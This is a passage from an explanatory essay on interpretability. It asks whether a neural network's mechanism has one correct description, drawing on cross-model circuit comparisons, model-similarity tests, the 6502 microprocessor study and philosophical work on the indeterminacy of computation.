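| Heads that attend to the previous word | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head therefore mattered most in each model. Xu also tested three other tasks, such as naming the next item in a sequence, and reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model shared both the same most important type of head and a similar effect from it. Xu concludes that asking for "the" circuit behind an ability makes no sense without specifying the model.

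The models probably have more in common than this suggests. S-inhibition heads do matter in OLMoE. Removing them hardly changed how often the right name came first, but it reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names from 3.95 to 0.95. All three models seem to depend on such heads to some extent, which a ranking by importance doesn't show. Two of the 12 combinations also look quite similar. When the task was to recall which city a person lives in, removing the heads that attend to the previous word lowered performance by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE.

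Xu also had only one trained copy of each model, so the differences could come from the architecture, the training text or chance. The groups of heads differed in size, and removing a larger group may do more damage. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of Xu's sentences, compared with 99.3% in the study by Wang and colleagues, which suggests the results depend on details of the test.

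### Comparing models without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva's test relies on the idea that if two models share an interpretation, altered versions of one model that keep its interpretation should look no more like that model than the other model does. The test works as follows:

1. Make an altered version of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task.
2. Check whether the first model's activations are more similar to those of its own altered version or to those of the second model. Similarity here means how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other.
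3. Do the same starting from the second model, and repeat with new altered versions.

The score is 1 if a model is closer to its own version in half of the comparisons, 0.5 if it is closer in three quarters of them, and 0 if it is closer in all of them.

They first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four algorithms that begin by sorting the list, but only 0.01 between those and the two that look for repeated numbers. The method can therefore detect partial similarity as well as a complete match.

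A comparison of GPT-2 models with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on the indirect object task gave average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. If the result holds up, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to a much larger one.

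The choice of altered versions determines the level of description, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge. For the language models, the altered versions differed only in heads that earlier studies had found unimportant, which makes the test rather strict. Suppose two networks both run the clock algorithm, one with frequency 1 and the other with frequency 5. No linear map can convert positions on one circle into positions on the other, so each network would resemble its own altered versions much more than it resembles the other network. The test would classify the two as different, even though both add angles. A low score between GPT-2 and Pythia may therefore reflect different representations rather than different algorithms. A high score within a family could also come partly from shared training text.

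### Whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Modular addition is an easy task, and there may be less variety among networks that do harder ones. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that both succeed are more likely to work alike. They call this the *contravariance principle* and use it to explain why networks trained on difficult tasks such as object recognition can be good models of the brain.

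The principle must hold for a fixed set of candidates, because adding a requirement can only rule candidates out. For example, ordinary addition and clock addition both give the right time if we only test sums below 12, but 10 + 3 rules out ordinary addition. In practice, though, developers use larger networks for harder tasks, which adds new candidates. The tiny networks that Méloux and colleagues studied show both effects, since harder tasks mostly reduced the number of explanations and wider layers increased it. (These were rival explanations of single networks, so they are only indirect evidence about differences between networks.)

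Having fewer solutions also doesn't guarantee that they are similar. If only two algorithms could solve a hard task, they could still differ as much as the clock and pizza algorithms do.

Xu's models were all trained on a very hard task, predicting text of every kind, yet they differed in which attention heads mattered most. Cao and Yamins could answer that these models are not very good at the task by current standards, or that attention heads are the wrong level at which to look for similarity. The second answer is reasonable, but then their principle must specify a level before anyone can test it. The principle seems a fairly good reason to expect similar algorithms in very capable networks, but a much weaker reason to expect the same neurons or frequencies, since the choice of those often makes little difference to performance.

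### What variety implies about a single network

Zhong and colleagues concluded that some networks run the clock algorithm and others run the pizza algorithm because their tests gave different results for different networks. If every network had fitted both algorithms equally well, they would have had no reason to say that the networks differed. So evidence of this kind of variety assumes that we can tell which of the two algorithms a given network runs.

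Because networks with the same ability can use different mechanisms, we can't infer that a network uses the clock algorithm just because it adds correctly, or that a circuit found in Pythia also exists in OLMo. Each network needs its own investigation, though each investigation may still have only one correct result.

Similarity between two networks also doesn't show that only one mechanism fits them. If we copy a network's weights to another computer, the two networks are alike at every level. But if the original fits both 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2 under different codes, so does the copy.

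A single network can also contain more than one algorithm. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Saying that such a network runs either algorithm would be partly true, and a full description would include which algorithm it uses on each circle.

The disagreement about the released clock network is more relevant to uniqueness, because the two research groups give conflicting accounts of the same weights. Zhong and colleagues say its attention layer adds the angles, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say it averages the points. Which account is right depends on what this network's attention layer passes to its neurons, so training more networks can't settle the question.

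## Where the comparison with computers fails

The idea that a physical thing implements an algorithm comes from computing, where it is rarely controversial. Nobody doubts, for example, that a pocket calculator adds. If networks resembled calculators closely enough, each might also have one correct description.

The comparison holds fully at the lowest level, because a network runs on a computer whose chips multiply and add numbers in a known order. No one disputes which arithmetic they perform. The disputes about GPT-2 small concern a higher-level description, in which that arithmetic amounts to finding the repeated name. No one designed this higher level, although engineers designed the one below it.

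### Voltages with a gap between them

Voltages vary continuously, just as activations do. Engineers get 0s and 1s from them by choosing two ranges and building parts that keep voltages within them. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate, a small circuit with two inputs and one output. Its low range is 0.2 to 0.7 volts and its high range is 1.0 to 1.5 volts. The output is high if both inputs are high, and low otherwise. Small variations within a range make no difference, and a voltage between the ranges, such as 0.85 volts, represents neither 0 nor 1.

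Without agreed ranges, one device can compute several functions. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, give the example of a gate that responds to three ranges, 0 to 3 volts (low), 4 to 6 (medium) and 7 to 10 (high):

| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| both low | low |
| exactly one high | high |
| any other pair | medium |

If only high voltages count as 1, the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, so the gate computes exclusive-or. If medium voltages count as 1 too, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Whoever built the gate could tell us which ranges to combine. Méloux and colleagues found a unit with three levels of activation in their exclusive-or network. We would also have to decide which of its levels to combine, but nobody built that unit with a threshold in mind.

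Continuous values are not always a problem. Training may produce activations that fall into well-separated groups, and then any threshold in the gap gives the same reading. Llama's activations did this for sums with and without a carried one. (The model hardly used that difference, so a clear gap doesn't show that a variable matters.)

The comparison also fails when matches are approximate. A logic gate that gave the wrong output 1% of the time would be faulty, but an algorithm that matches a network on 99% of interchange interventions counts as a success. Two algorithms could each reach 99% and still disagree with each other on up to 2% of the interventions. If we require a 100% match, we may have to reject both, or accept only an algorithm that reproduces all the network's mistakes.

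### A specification and a training objective

We can call a logic gate faulty because engineers specified what each part of the computer should do. A neural network has only a training objective, which scores its outputs, so two networks that reach the same outputs by different steps get the same score.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, point out that many kinds of network can approximate any function, so in principle they could solve a task by any algorithm. They think other pressures, such as a penalty on large weights, narrow the choice considerably. Suppose a network has to output 6x. Its middle unit multiplies x by a weight a, and its output unit multiplies the result by b. Any weights with a × b = 6 will do, including 1 and 6, or 2 and 3. If training also penalises a² + b², the penalty is 37 for the first pair and 13 for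 the second. It is smallest, at 12, when both weights are √6 or both are −√6, which narrows the choice to two pairs.

Details of the data can change the algorithm a network learns, as well as its weights. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a version of exclusive-or, from work by Jarvis and colleagues, in which each of the four inputs has an extra coordinate that indicates the answer. When the two answers are far apart on that coordinate, the network learns to use it directly and needs only two neurons. When they are close together, the network learns exclusive-or itself, with a separate neuron for each of the four inputs. The two solutions are easy to tell apart by looking at the neurons.

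This is encouraging because it suggests that training can partly serve as a specification. However, training only limits which networks are produced, and a trained network may still fit several descriptions. Training also leaves no account of what each part is for. If a chip's adder returns 9 for 4 + 4, the specification lets us say that it adds incorrectly, rather than that it correctly computes a different function. We can use a network's objective to identify a wrong final answer, but not to determine which intermediate value was wrong, or whether the network was adding incorrectly or computing something else.

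### Programs and processors

A processor can run a game and then a spreadsheet because it reads its program from a separate memory. It fetches an instruction, such as one to add two stored numbers, carries it out, and fetches the next. We can learn which algorithm a game uses by reading the game's code, but we have to study the chip to learn how it adds.

A neural network's weights act as both the program and the hardware that runs it. The network uses the same weights for every task, often through shared circuits, and has no separate code where one could look up the steps for a single task. A prompt is a little like a program, since it affects what the network does, but a request to translate a sentence into French doesn't list the steps of translation.

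Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, show how easy it is to confuse what a part does with a task that needs it. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64. The simulation gave them access to all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, the tiny switches that make up its gates. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with how it actually works.

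In one experiment, they forced a single transistor to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They repeated this for each transistor:

| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| none | 1,565 |
| one | 186 |
| two | 200 |
| all three | 1,560 |

The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed belong to adders and other simple parts that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as someone who knew nothing about computers might, that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. Disabling one of these transistors probably stops only Donkey Kong because the opening of that game needs an operation that the other two openings don't, though a fourth game might need it as well. The experiment correctly identified which transistors mattered for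 each game, but it didn't show what they do.

Their other methods had similar results. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel had a certain brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. They also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but the matches revealed little about how the chip processes information.

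The chip has an accepted description in terms of adders and memory, and the neuroscience methods applied to it failed to find that description despite complete access. Conflicting results from interpretability methods therefore don't show that a network has no single mechanism. A clear result also deserves some suspicion, because a "circuit for the indirect object task" could be like the transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong from running, even though they had no function specific to that game.

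Interchange interventions are a better test than this kind of damage. But to swap the numbers the chip is adding, we need to suspect that it has an adder and know which wires carry those numbers. Jonas and Kording say it would have helped to know that there were adders to look for, and to control the code the chip was running. Researchers who study neural networks can choose the inputs, which gives them some of that control, but they don't have a list of parts to look for.

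### Fixed inputs and outputs

A network looks much more like a chip than like Putnam's rock. The rock had no inputs or outputs, so it was easy to match with any sequence of states. Even with a brain, it can be unclear what the inputs are. Fresco and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that a change in temperature could be either a signal or interference. We can ask the designer of an artefact which it is, but a brain has "no Designer to interview, no blueprint to consult".

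A language model's developers have settled what its inputs and outputs are. The model takes in numbered pieces of text and produces probabilities for the next piece. This excludes every algorithm that would give different probabilities, but it does not determine the steps in between. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues that even the theories that block Putnam's conclusion allow one system to implement several complex automata at once.

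### Swapping 0 and 1

Some ambiguity remains even in a chip with a specification and fixed voltage ranges. In the gate with two ranges, nothing about a high voltage makes it a 1. We can let high stand for 1 and low for 0, or the reverse:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
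| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

With the first labels, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so this is an AND gate. With the second, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is no fact about which of the two functions the gate computes, and call this the *indeterminacy of computation*.

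A few functions stay the same after the swap. A NOT gate, for example, still turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. But Fresco and colleagues show that such functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. They make up 4 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, and each of the four only copies or reverses one input. With five inputs, the share is 1 in 65,536.

*Swapping ones and zeroes* (Pruss, 2020) shows that fixing the meaning of a device's inputs and outputs doesn't remove the ambiguity inside it. Suppose a calculator adds 2 and 3. On the usual account, it converts them to the binary numbers 0010 and 0011, adds these to get 0101, and displays 5. If we swap the labels on the internal voltages, it converts 2 and 3 to 1101 and 1100, combines these by an unfamiliar operation to get 1010, and converts that to 5. Both accounts give the keys and the display the same meaning, and both predict what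 would happen if we tampered with any of the wires.

We would normally choose the first account because the designers had it in mind. Pruss imagines an eccentric engineer who builds a calculator without deciding between the two. Then nothing seems to make one account correct rather than the other.

The same swap works for the same-or-different task that Geiger and colleagues use. In their algorithm, B1 and B2 are each 1 if the corresponding pair matches, but we could instead let 1 mean that the pair differs. The last step, which checks whether B1 equals B2, would not change, because two values are equal exactly when their opposites are equal. So the network could be checking for matches or for differences, and we could not determine which by intervening on it.

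### What might settle the labels

Some philosophers think that what the voltages represent can settle which function the gate computes. Shagrir supports this view in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* with an example of a gate that controls a robot arm, which we can adapt to the gate above. Suppose the arm has a pressure sensor on each side of its grip. If pressure raises the voltage and a high output moves the arm, the arm moves only when there is pressure on both sides. AND explains this behaviour. If pressure lowers the voltage and a low output moves the arm, the same gate moves the arm when there is pressure on either side, and OR explains it. Shagrir argues that the gate computes different functions in the two arms because its voltages represent different things.

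The philosopher Frances Egan, whose book Shagrir is discussing, disagrees. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she says that the explanation needs only the causal facts about which voltages the gate receives and how it responds, not what the voltages represent.

Egan seems right that the wiring explains how each arm moves. But we still have to decide whether to count pressure and movement as 1 or 0. If we count their absence as 1, the first arm's gate computes OR, because the arm stays still when either side lacks pressure. Shagrir similarly says that the indeterminacy can extend to the whole system.

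Philosophers have made many other proposals. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that some appeal to a part's purpose or its immediate surroundings, and others to what scientists want to explain. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that the physical facts alone never determine how to group a system's states or what those states stand for.

In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst tries to identify computations without appealing to representation. According to Fresco and colleagues, he identifies them by physical properties such as actual voltages. They object that two AND gates with different voltage ranges would then compute different functions.

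The rule that an activation must stand for its own value has the same fault. In the network whose middle unit holds x + 1 and whose output unit doubles it, we can double everything that goes into the middle unit and halve its outgoing weight. The middle unit then holds 2x + 2 and the output unit only copies it, so the rule implies that the network now follows a different algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell treat rescaling as leaving the algorithm unchanged, which seems more sensible.

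Fresco and colleagues look to neighbouring parts to work out which operation a part performs. Their example is a neurone that helps locusts avoid collisions by combining signals about an approaching object's size and speed. The place where the signals merge could be adding or multiplying, because adding logarithms is a way to multiply. For example, 4 is 2² and 8 is 2³, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 2⁵, which is 32. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues found evidence that earlier parts of the neurone convert the signals into something like logarithms and that a later part reverses the conversion, so the neurone as a whole multiplies.

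That was a real discovery, and researchers can study a unit's neighbours much more easily in a network than in a locust. But Fresco and colleagues concede that the merging step, taken alone, still fits both descriptions, and that the neighbours may also be open to rival interpretations. This happens in the network that adds 1 and then doubles. If we relabel its middle unit as 2x, the steps on either side fit the new label just as well as the old one.

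For a single gate, we can avoid the problem by leaving out the 0s and 1s and saying that the output is high only if both inputs are high. Fresco and colleagues consider a similar move, saying only that the gate computes either AND or OR, but they reject it because it is less informative and would end the search for relevant neighbours too early. Still, the voltage description is a complete description of the gate itself. The equivalent for a network is its full arithmetic. To shorten that into an explanation, someone has to decide which activations to treat as the same. A chip's engineers make this decision for voltages before they build the chip.
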